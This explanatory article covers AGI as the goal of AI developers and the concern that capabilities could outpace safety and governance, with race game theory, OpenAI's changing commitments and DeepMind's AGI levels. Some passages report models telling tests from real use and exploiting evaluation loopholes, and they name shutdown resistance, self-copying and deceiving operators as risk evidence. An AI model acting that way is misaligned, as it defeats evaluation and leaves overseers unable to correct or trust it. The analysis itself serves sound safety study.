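# AGI as the stated goal of leading AI developers, and the concern that it could outpace safety research and governance

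## What AGI means and what it would be for safety to fall behind

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. A narrow AI system, by contrast, may be superb at translation or chess but useless at anything else. The term AGI became common in the early 2000s, though the goal dates from the field's founding in the 1950s. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* notes that there is no agreed test for whether a system is AGI. Several of the largest AI companies say they aim to build AGI or something beyond it. Many researchers, and since 2026 the heads of several of those companies, have warned that AI's capabilities may grow faster than people's ability to understand, control and govern it.

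Developers and researchers set different thresholds for AGI. OpenAI's definition is based on economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares an AI with a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, weights them equally, and tests models on them much as psychologists test people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A high total can hide such a gap, since a model that scored 90 percent without this ability would still forget each day's work. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers the phrase "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he uses it to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks,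 and running in millions of copies at once.

Some critics reject the idea of AGI. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists at all, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general either, so matching it proves little. These are fair objections to the term, but they do less to weaken the safety concern, which depends on particular abilities (doing AI research, breaking into computers, acting for long stretches without supervision) that a model could have without fully meeting any definition of AGI. In the spring of 2026, Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* described the models of the time as uneven in this way, superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost everyone at others.

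Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable models of the time.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages in how frontier labs make a model. In pretraining, developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. The network consists of layers of simple units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between them whenever the network makes a mistake. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers then refine the model, largely by reinforcement learning, in which they reward outputs that people prefer or answers that a program confirms are correct, as in mathematics and coding. Developers choose the data and the rewards but do not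 write the model's behaviour line by line, so they have to test the model to find out what it can do and what it tends to do.

### Capabilities, safety research and governance

A model's capabilities are the things it can do, wanted or not. Safety research is work to understand, test, secure and align AI systems. Aligning a system means making it pursue what its developers and users intend. Safety research uses the same chips as a lab's other work, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that compute used for safety can't also serve customers or develop more capable models. Governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that constrain how people build and use AI.

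The line between capabilities and safety research is harder to draw than these definitions suggest. Rewarding a model for answers that people prefer makes it more likely to do what its users ask, which sounds like alignment, but it also makes a better product. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this overlap statistically. It combined the results of a few dozen models on ordinary capability benchmarks into one score per model, then measured how closely the models' rankings on various safety benchmarks matched their ranking on that score. For MT-Bench, a conversation test then commonly used to measure alignment with human preferences, the correlation was 78.7 percent. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at only 67.5 percent on average, though this comparison slightly favors the case for overlap because a pooled score is less noisy than any single test. A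 lab could therefore train a bigger model, get a higher "alignment" score and advertise it as progress on safety.

Defenders of alignment research reply that a system's abilities are distinct from how readily people can direct it. In an unfamiliar situation, a model might keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal. Ren and colleagues distrust arguments of this kind, but their results do not refute this one. If the dangerous cases are rare and strange, a benchmark of everyday conversation would miss them, and its scores would therefore track general ability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) offers a workable rule that research counts as safety work if it improves safety relative to capabilities. Any company's safety spending figure depends on whether it applies a rule like that or a looser one.

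### The concern as an argument

The concern that safety could fall behind predates the AI industry. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that human understanding of machines should develop "pari passu", or at an equal pace, with their performance. The present form of the argument has five premises.

1. The capabilities of AI systems are growing fast.
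2. Understanding of these systems, and the means to control them, grow more slowly.
3. Laws and institutions change more slowly still.
4. Mistakes with very capable systems may be irreversible.
5. Competition stops any one developer from waiting until the rest catches up.

If all five premises hold, some developer will probably run a system sooner or later that nobody can reliably control, and there may be no second try. Rules often lag behind a technology. They lagged behind cars for decades, and societies learned from the accidents. Learning that way would be too dangerous if the errors were irreversible, and competition keeps a lab that sees the problem from simply stopping to wait. Someone can therefore accept that rules lag behind AI and still reject the conclusion, if they think errors will stay correctable.

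Evidence on the growth of capabilities is the easiest to find. METR, an evaluation organisation, tracks the length of the tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. A long plateau in such measures would count against the premise, and so would rising scores that made no difference to real work. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap" between test scores and real work, because tests omit much of the complexity of actual jobs. In early 2026, they thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

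There is no comparable measure of understanding, so "more slowly" is imprecise, but one can check whether safety methods keep working as models improve. Bengio and colleagues reported that models were increasingly distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. That supports the premise, while methods that correctly predicted how models behave in real use, and kept doing so for each stronger generation, would undermine it.

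Law has fallen behind if a capability arrives before the binding rule meant to cover it takes effect. In 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, documents that describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some of them legal duties. Even if law has fallen behind, faster law would not necessarily help, because evidence about the risks arrives late. A legislature that acts before it has evidence may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

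Irreversibility is the hardest premise to test, because only the disaster itself would confirm it conclusively. Wiener based it on speed, arguing that when a machine acts on information faster than its operators can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Systems that resist shutdown, copy themselves or hide what they are doing would be evidence for it. A record of serious failures that operators noticed and undid would be evidence against it, but only for systems no stronger than the ones that failed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites survey data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophic outcomes. These are judgements about something nobody has observed and should be weighed as such.

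### Two labs and a payoff table

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier labs, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A simple game shows how such pressure could keep two labs from slowing down even if both would like to be careful. Labs A and B each choose either to race or to slow down until safety work catches up. The payoffs are invented, and A's is listed first in each cell.

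| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If lab B slows down, lab A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, so both race and each gets 1 when each could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* applied to the labs' position in September 2026. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) had already described the general form of the game for AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They also questioned its assumption that arriving first is worth a lot, since latecomers do better in many markets. If a lab slowed down alone and lost little, or if its rivals followed, that would be evidence against the premise.

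Suppose next that the labs can check on each other. Both promise to slow down, and if one cheats, its rival has probability *q* of noticing in time to speed up too. Cheating yields 4 if it goes unnoticed and 1 if it does not, for an average of 4 − 3*q*. Keeping the promise yields 3, so cheating is the worse choice once *q* exceeds one third. But inspection costs money, and neither lab will spend more than 2 on it, because each gains only 2 by moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint.

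Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives the corresponding condition for rival countries. Because computing power keeps growing during a pause, a secret programme needs less and less time to reach the frontier, which leaves the other side less and less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, which uses illustrative inputs, an agreement is sustainable for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that restraint between companies is also harder to sustain the longer a firm can hide a new model before deployment, because the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

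A second way out of the trap does not require inspectors. If the reward for racing alone in the table falls from 4 to 2, because a lab that wins recklessly may lose control of its own system, A prefers to slow when B slows (3 against 2) but still prefers to race when B races (1 against 0). Both labs slowing and both labs racing are then stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each lab expects the other to do. If the reward for mutual racing also falls, from 1 to −1, because a catastrophe would reach everyone, slowing is better for each lab whatever the other does.

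In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, racing is the only equilibrium when risk is low, either racing or restraint is possible when risk is moderate, and restraint is the only equilibrium when risk is high. Roussel and colleagues find much the same progression for two states. As the perceived harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence rises, the race becomes a problem of trust, and then pausing becomes something each side wants in its own interest. At some levels of perceived harm, however, the leader pauses while the laggard races.

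The game the labs are playing therefore depends on the size of the danger. The table assumes that both labs prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but a lab that thinks the risk is small need not agree. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs in which two unsafe developers earn 2 each per round and two safe ones earn 1 each. Over the whole race, mutual safety pays more only if the accumulated risk can rise above about 13 percent. Below that, two racing labs are not trapped by their own standards, because they prefer this outcome to mutual restraint. The table does not include the harm to everyone else.

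*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs. In the model, they race through a stretch of development in 18 months, when it would take 69 months under a common rule. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety benefit.

### When AI does the research

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing a growing share of the work of building its successors. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion." Many have since questioned this claim. Good made the benefits conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

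The process need not be explosive to widen the gap. Both of Gan's papers use a model in which the pace of progress is

pace = φ(*F*) × √(research compute)

Here *F* is capability, running from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The factor φ is research productivity, which grows tenfold over that range because more capable AI is a better research assistant. Because of the square root, quadrupling compute only doubles the pace. A lab at full speed still takes about 15 months to raise *F* from 0 to 0.5, then only 3 months to reach 1. In the model, safety knowledge accumulates at a steady monthly rate, so those last 3 months bring half of the capability gain but a sixth of the safety knowledge. The 18-month total comes from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and the scale of *F* is a modelling choice,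 so the proportions illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions.

Gan also assumes that safety research advances at a steady rate, and this is the most debatable assumption. If stronger models speed up interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing as much as they speed up capability research, safety knowledge would grow rapidly in the same 3 months and the gap could narrow. Some safety work looks well suited to this, because building tests and searching through a network's internals is largely software engineering. Other safety work looks less suited, because reinforcement learning is strong where a program can check the answer, and no program can check whether a model has hidden aims. Another difficulty is that researchers would be relying on a system nobody fully understands to evaluate the safety of the next one.

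How labs divide their compute matters too. In Gan's model, a lab going at full speed gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research and 5 percent to safety, and quadrupling the safety share makes safety learning only one and a half times as fast. More time has a larger effect, since a year of safety work at the ordinary rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. This is the argument for a pause, a temporary stop to training models above some level, and for pacing, which slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. But delay also prolongs exposure to any dangerous models that already exist. If there is no safety learning and the danger comes only from models already in use, slowing down increases the total risk in Gan's model.

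## OpenAI's mission to build AGI, from the 2018 Charter to the 2026 principles

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Since 2018 it has described its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". This wording has hardly changed, but OpenAI has changed many of the promises it made alongside it, including those about safety, investors' profits and what it would do if another lab got close to AGI first.

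### The promise to stop and assist

In its Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". OpenAI intends to build such systems itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build them. It states that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity.

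The Charter's most unusual promise is in its section on long-term safety. OpenAI worries that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be the project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

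The promise is a way out of the race between two labs described earlier. If the lab in second place joins the leader, the leader no longer has a close competitor and can take its time. One lab can make this promise on its own, without inspectors or a treaty.

The clause works best when one lab is clearly ahead. Suppose a careful rival has a 60 percent chance of reaching AGI within two years and OpenAI has a 20 percent chance. The trigger condition holds, and OpenAI should stop. If both have a 60 percent chance, the rival is close, but it isn't obvious that it will get there "before we do", so OpenAI could reasonably carry on. The clause therefore gives the least guidance in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is worst. OpenAI would also judge whether the rival's values qualify, and the Charter contains no test for that.

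Another of the Charter's principles is in tension with this promise. OpenAI argues that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to address AGI's effects on society. Safety-minded organisations usually give this reason for building the technology they worry about. A lab that follows this principle will seldom be far enough behind for the promise to apply.

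### The 2023 case for gradual deployment

In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described AGI more loosely, as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", and explained why the company released its models instead of keeping them in the lab until they were ready.

OpenAI argued that nobody can plan for AGI without seeing real systems in use, because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong. If a lab releases a series of systems, each somewhat stronger than the last, people can see what they do, the economy can adjust, and legislators have time to write rules while mistakes still do little harm. With a sudden jump, society gets "one shot to get it right". For the same reason, OpenAI preferred a slow takeoff, meaning gradual progress from AGI to much stronger systems, and expected that labs would have to coordinate to slow down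 at critical moments. It also thought the most advanced projects might at some point have to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models, an early version of what people now call pacing.

This argument holds as long as each system fails in much the same ways as the next. Experience with a chatbot that invents facts is little help with an agent that hides what it is doing. Deployment also carries a risk that OpenAI listed, "accelerating an unsafe race", since a successful product attracts competitors and money. OpenAI promised to change its plans significantly if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, but did not say what would count as a shift.

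OpenAI also wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase, a goal close to addressing the concern that AGI could outpace safety research. But in the same paragraph it called discussing the two separately a "false dichotomy", and it offered no way to measure either kind of progress.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the sceptical blogger Scott Alexander compared OpenAI's statement to an imagined one from ExxonMobil, a fine-sounding promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat. The comparison is apt about the timing, since both companies promise caution later while carrying on with their work now. It is less fair about the reasons, because OpenAI maintained that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and an oil company can't make a similar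 claim about its wells.

OpenAI pointed to its structure as evidence of good faith, citing the Charter's promise to assist other AGI projects, a cap (since removed) on what shareholders could earn, and control by a nonprofit. The nonprofit could override the business and even cancel its obligations to shareholders if safety required it.

### The word "safely" in the tax filings

American nonprofits describe their mission each year on a tax form, and the tax authority can use that description to judge whether they should remain tax-exempt. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's nine filings for 2016 to 2024 and found six versions of the mission.

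| Filing for | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First version: advance "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, free of any need for financial return; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly |
| 2018 | The passage on openness disappears |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | "Digital intelligence" becomes "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; OpenAI will now develop safe AI itself |
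| 2022 | "Benefits humanity" becomes "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | A single sentence remains, with no mention of safety or of financial return |

The loss of "safely" drew the most attention. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the word had been in every earlier filing, but the texts she reproduces show that it first appeared in the filing for 2022. The older versions all mentioned "safe" AI technology, so the 2024 text is the first without any reference to safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, said it signals that OpenAI prioritizes profit over safety. He also argued that it is hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission does not mention it.

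OpenAI's explanation, which Gioino quotes, is that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal", and that it still planned to pursue that goal mainly by attempting to build safe AGI. This explanation is partly plausible. The sentence left in the 2024 filing is the mission sentence from the 2018 Charter, so OpenAI was matching the filing to its best-known text. OpenAI removed the openness passage in the same year that the Charter warned it would publish less for safety reasons, so that edit at least had a public explanation. But the phrase about financial return had appeared in every filing since the first, and the Charter has no equivalent. OpenAI dropped it while preparing to give investors ordinary, uncapped shares.

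### AGI in the contracts with Microsoft

For several years, a large amount of money depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once AGI arrived. A company could therefore invest billions in OpenAI without acquiring a claim on the AGI described in the Charter.

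A contract like this needs a way to tell when AGI has arrived, and "most economically valuable work" is too vague to serve as a legal test. According to documents that The Information obtained and Willison cites, a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is a strange definition of intelligence, since a very profitable narrow product might meet it when a brilliant system that OpenAI gave away did not. It makes more sense as investor protection, because Microsoft could lose its rights only once OpenAI's technology could generate enough profit to pay the early investors in full.

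OpenAI also stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft from a late declaration or none. In October 2025 the two companies changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration, as OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* pointed out that OpenAI could no longer make the decision alone. The announcement did not say who would choose the experts.

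OpenAI would still share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until that confirmation or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products, however, now ran to 2032 and covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The original idea of keeping AGI out of commercial hands had therefore been abandoned before the clause itself was removed.

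In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI stated jointly that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026), in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, said that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Willison and analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, and none of the announced terms depends on the panel, though it may survive in the unpublished contract.

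No outside body has a public role in deciding whether OpenAI has reached AGI. In August 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told Time that he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Under the older contracts, such a statement could have started a dispute worth billions, but now it is mostly a matter of opinion.

### The 2025 restructuring

Since 2019, OpenAI had run its business through a for-profit subsidiary controlled by its nonprofit. In 2024 it proposed to end that control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities, and both objected. OpenAI then proposed instead that the business become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keep control of it.

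OpenAI stressed in *Built to benefit everyone* that its nonprofit Foundation and the company have the same mission. The Foundation received about 26 percent of the equity and Microsoft about 27 percent. The Foundation also holds a special class of stock that lets it alone appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them too. Gioino criticized the arrangement as the nonprofit giving up 74 percent of its control, but this confuses ownership with control.

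The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions for OpenAI's recapitalization, most of which also appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

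The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally asked for models to be delayed twice and had caused other delays by requesting more data. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, calls this testimony encouraging in its September 2026 review. But it found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. It also quotes Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, as testifying that the company "ensures safety" while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) includes independent testing of AI models among the work the Foundation plans to fund, but funding safety tests is different from supervising the company that builds the models.

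The boards overlap almost completely. The agreements required a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI met that condition in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, notes that this makes only two such directors out of eleven.

### The 2026 principles

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, sets out five principles to guide OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It is more than twice as long as the Charter but uses "AGI" only twice, compared with twelve times in the Charter. It keeps the mission sentence but omits the Charter's concern about a late-stage race and its promise to stop competing and assist another project.

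Much of the text contrasts a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which that power is spread among people. Altman argues for giving general AI to as many people as possible, and defends OpenAI's enormous purchases of computing power on the same grounds. Under the principle of resilience, he writes that no lab can secure a good future alone. For instance, if a model made it easier to create a new pathogen, society would need defences that work against any pathogen, whoever built the model.

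One sentence in the 2026 principles comes close to the Charter's promise. OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure that serious alignment or safety problems are sufficiently solved "before proceeding further with our work". The Charter's promise applies only when a rival is ahead, while this sentence might also require OpenAI to stop if it were in the lead with an unsafe model. The new sentence is otherwise weaker, because it states only an expectation and gives no threshold, whereas the Charter commits OpenAI to a particular action and suggests a threshold with a probability and a date.

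OpenAI explains changes of this kind with its fifth principle, adaptability. Altman writes that the future is very unpredictable and that OpenAI must be ready to update its positions as it learns. His example is GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) OpenAI had been nervous about releasing. He now calls that worry misplaced but credits it with leading OpenAI to gradual deployment. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* interprets the principle as reserving the right to change course. Altman attaches the condition that OpenAI will be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change.

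### Is the Charter still in force?

*Our principles* does not withdraw or even mention the Charter. When Not For Private Gain checked in September 2026, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website, including the promise to step aside for a safer project. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, therefore went too far in concluding from the comparison that OpenAI would no longer do so.

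The Charter also has more legal backing than it had in 2018. In the California memorandum, OpenAI agrees that the new company, a public benefit corporation (PBC), will publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The Delaware announcement is more direct and lists the use of those principles among the company's commitments. The California memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing, and disputes under it go to a court in San Francisco.

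So the Charter is in force, but it is unclear how firmly it binds OpenAI. Both agreements identify it by its web address, and neither specifies whether OpenAI may edit the page. California must get 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's legal mission, but changes to the Charter are not listed as requiring notice. No court has applied the Charter's promise to assist a rival, and its terms are imprecise. The clause gives a "typical" trigger, leaves the specifics to later agreements and depends on whether the rival is "value-aligned".

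OpenAI rarely refers to the Charter. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) says the five principles guide its work. The coalition Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm in its first annual report that it still stands by the promise and to describe how it has prepared to keep it. OpenAI had not published that report when the coalition wrote.

### From AGI to an automated researcher

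As AGI faded from OpenAI's principles, a more specific goal took its place. In August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin*. A few months later he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced that they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would "define what that means" when the time came, rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met an intermediate goal, an "automated research intern".

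The 2028 target has since softened. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, write that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working in tandem with its own staff. This is well short of full autonomy, and because no one has specified the fraction, OpenAI could declare success at many different points.

Research automation is still more relevant to the safety concern than AGI is, because it drives recursive self-improvement. Altman and Pachocki expect that within a few years, AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress. They want this partly for safety, arguing that alignment is a hard research problem and that people will need AI systems to help them test ideas and find mistakes. OpenAI's plan therefore depends on safety work speeding up too, whereas Gan's model assumes it does not.

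The same plan lists "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth as another of the company's main goals. The phrase suggests a product that people subscribe to, whereas in 2018 OpenAI described AGI as a threshold that one project might cross once, affecting the whole world.

OpenAI's leaders have asked for the AI race to slow down, as *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported in September. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still think it imperative to build smarter AI, but they want limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", which the Charter does not set. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the labs would agree on those limits together and put safeguards in place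 before each increase in capability.

### Weaker commitments or newer language?

OpenAI's language may have changed because its technology did. In 2018 AGI was a distant prospect and OpenAI had nothing to sell. By 2026 people were using its models for work and study every day, and it had to answer questions about jobs, schools and political power that the Charter barely touches. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a similar shift, from a future AGI to a tool that is already changing society, but adds that the new stance against concentrated power may also be a response to political pressure and looming regulation.

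OpenAI's account is similar. Altman and Pachocki divide its history into a research phase aimed at AGI, a product phase, and a third phase, now beginning, in which the main task is to make advanced AI cheap, safe and available to everyone. Altman has given another reason for talking less about AGI. In a blog passage that Desmarais quotes, he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is for nobody to have the ring. If he is right, a company that constantly announces its pursuit of AGI makes the race worse.

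This explanation accounts well for the vocabulary and the new material on prosperity and resilience, but not for the absence of the Charter's promise about what OpenAI would do if a competitor came close to AGI. That question still matters now that OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and it has become more pressing with several labs near the frontier. OpenAI promises in the 2026 document to be transparent about changes to its principles, but it has not explained this omission.

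The other reading is that the commitments weakened, and the evidence for this is strong where money or competition is at stake. The cap on investors' returns, the line about financial return and the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's licence are all gone. Each had limited what OpenAI or its investors could gain from reaching AGI first, and OpenAI replaced them with nothing comparable. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that the company dissolved four safety-focused teams in roughly two years, including the Superalignment team, to which it had pledged 20 percent of its computing power. This is weaker evidence than the contracts, because the teams' work may have continued after they were closed.

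Oversight of OpenAI's releases, though, has become stronger. In 2018, OpenAI alone decided whether to keep its promises. It has since made written commitments to two attorneys general, and a committee with the authority to stop a release has already delayed some. Anyone who argues that safety simply lost ground at OpenAI has to account for these changes, perhaps by arguing that part-time directors without staff can't use the authority well.

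The promise to assist probably suited a small lab, but keeping it today would probably mean handing the work of a company valued at $852 billion in March 2026 to a competitor, which is a reason to doubt that OpenAI would do it. The outcome could depend largely on whether the decision to stop competing counts as a "safety and security" issue under the 2025 agreements. If it does, the directors must make it without regard to what shareholders would lose, but if it is an ordinary business decision, they may take those losses into account. OpenAI has not published how it interprets the phrase.

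## How Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Chinese developers state the aim

OpenAI's competitors have similar ambitions but use different words. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI lab, aims to build AGI. Anthropic writes of "powerful AI", Meta of "personal superintelligence" and Microsoft of "humanist superintelligence". Some of these terms describe far more capable systems than others, and few come with a safety condition that an outsider could check.

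### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg came up with the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 for a colleague's book, unaware that Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. Legg later co-wrote the lab's best-known attempt to define the term, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The paper rates systems on performance and generality instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks it can do that well, rated as either narrow or general.

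| Level | Performance | A narrow system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers such as Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays Go |
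| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

The percentiles compare a model only with people who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is measured against that of fluent writers. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023, chatbots such as ChatGPT were at Level 2 for writing short essays but Level 1 for mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues called them "Emerging AGI". Their 2025 revision still listed no public system as "Competent AGI", the level they think best matches many older ideas of AGI.

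Gemini 4, Google's current model, is harder to classify. Models of its generation write code and do mathematics at Level 3 or above, but the scheme rates a system by the level it reaches on most tasks. "Competent AGI" is probably the right label now, because such models do most text-based work at least as well as the median skilled adult. Someone who put more weight on video, long-term learning and social judgement could still defend "Emerging AGI". The scheme is too loosely defined to show which label is correct, since Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark and didn't specify which tasks count or how many a system has to master.

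The scheme is more useful for comparing developers. Morris and colleagues put the definition in OpenAI's Charter at Level 4 and Legg's original definition at Level 2, so two labs can use "AGI" to mean very different machines. Amodei's "powerful AI" would outperform the most capable humans at anything a person can do through a computer. That is close to Level 5 on this scale, which Morris and colleagues call superintelligence.

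They expect most of the risk below Level 3 to come from people misusing or over-trusting the system, and the gravest concerns, such as a system deceiving its operators, to arise mainly at Levels 4 and 5. They rate autonomy separately, because a company could build a very capable system and still let it act only when a person asks. They also warn that progress from one level to the next could outpace regulation or diplomacy.

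Critics have found two main weaknesses in the scheme proposed by Morris and colleagues. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that it treats generality as all or nothing. They grade generality in several steps in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the scheme's clarity about autonomy but points out that the choice of benchmarks, certification and future revisions remain linked to Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the result.

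In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tried to fill the gap in measurement. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition, and propose testing each with private tasks that an independent party audits. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks, producing a profile of the system's strengths and weaknesses relative to theirs. These adults are an easier comparison group than the skilled adults used by Morris and colleagues, so a system could pass the median here and still fall short of Level 2. Good tests for learning, attention, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) and social cognition mostly did not exist yet. The profile also doesn't cover what a system tends to do with its abilities, which matters at least as much for safety.

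### The 2025 safety plan

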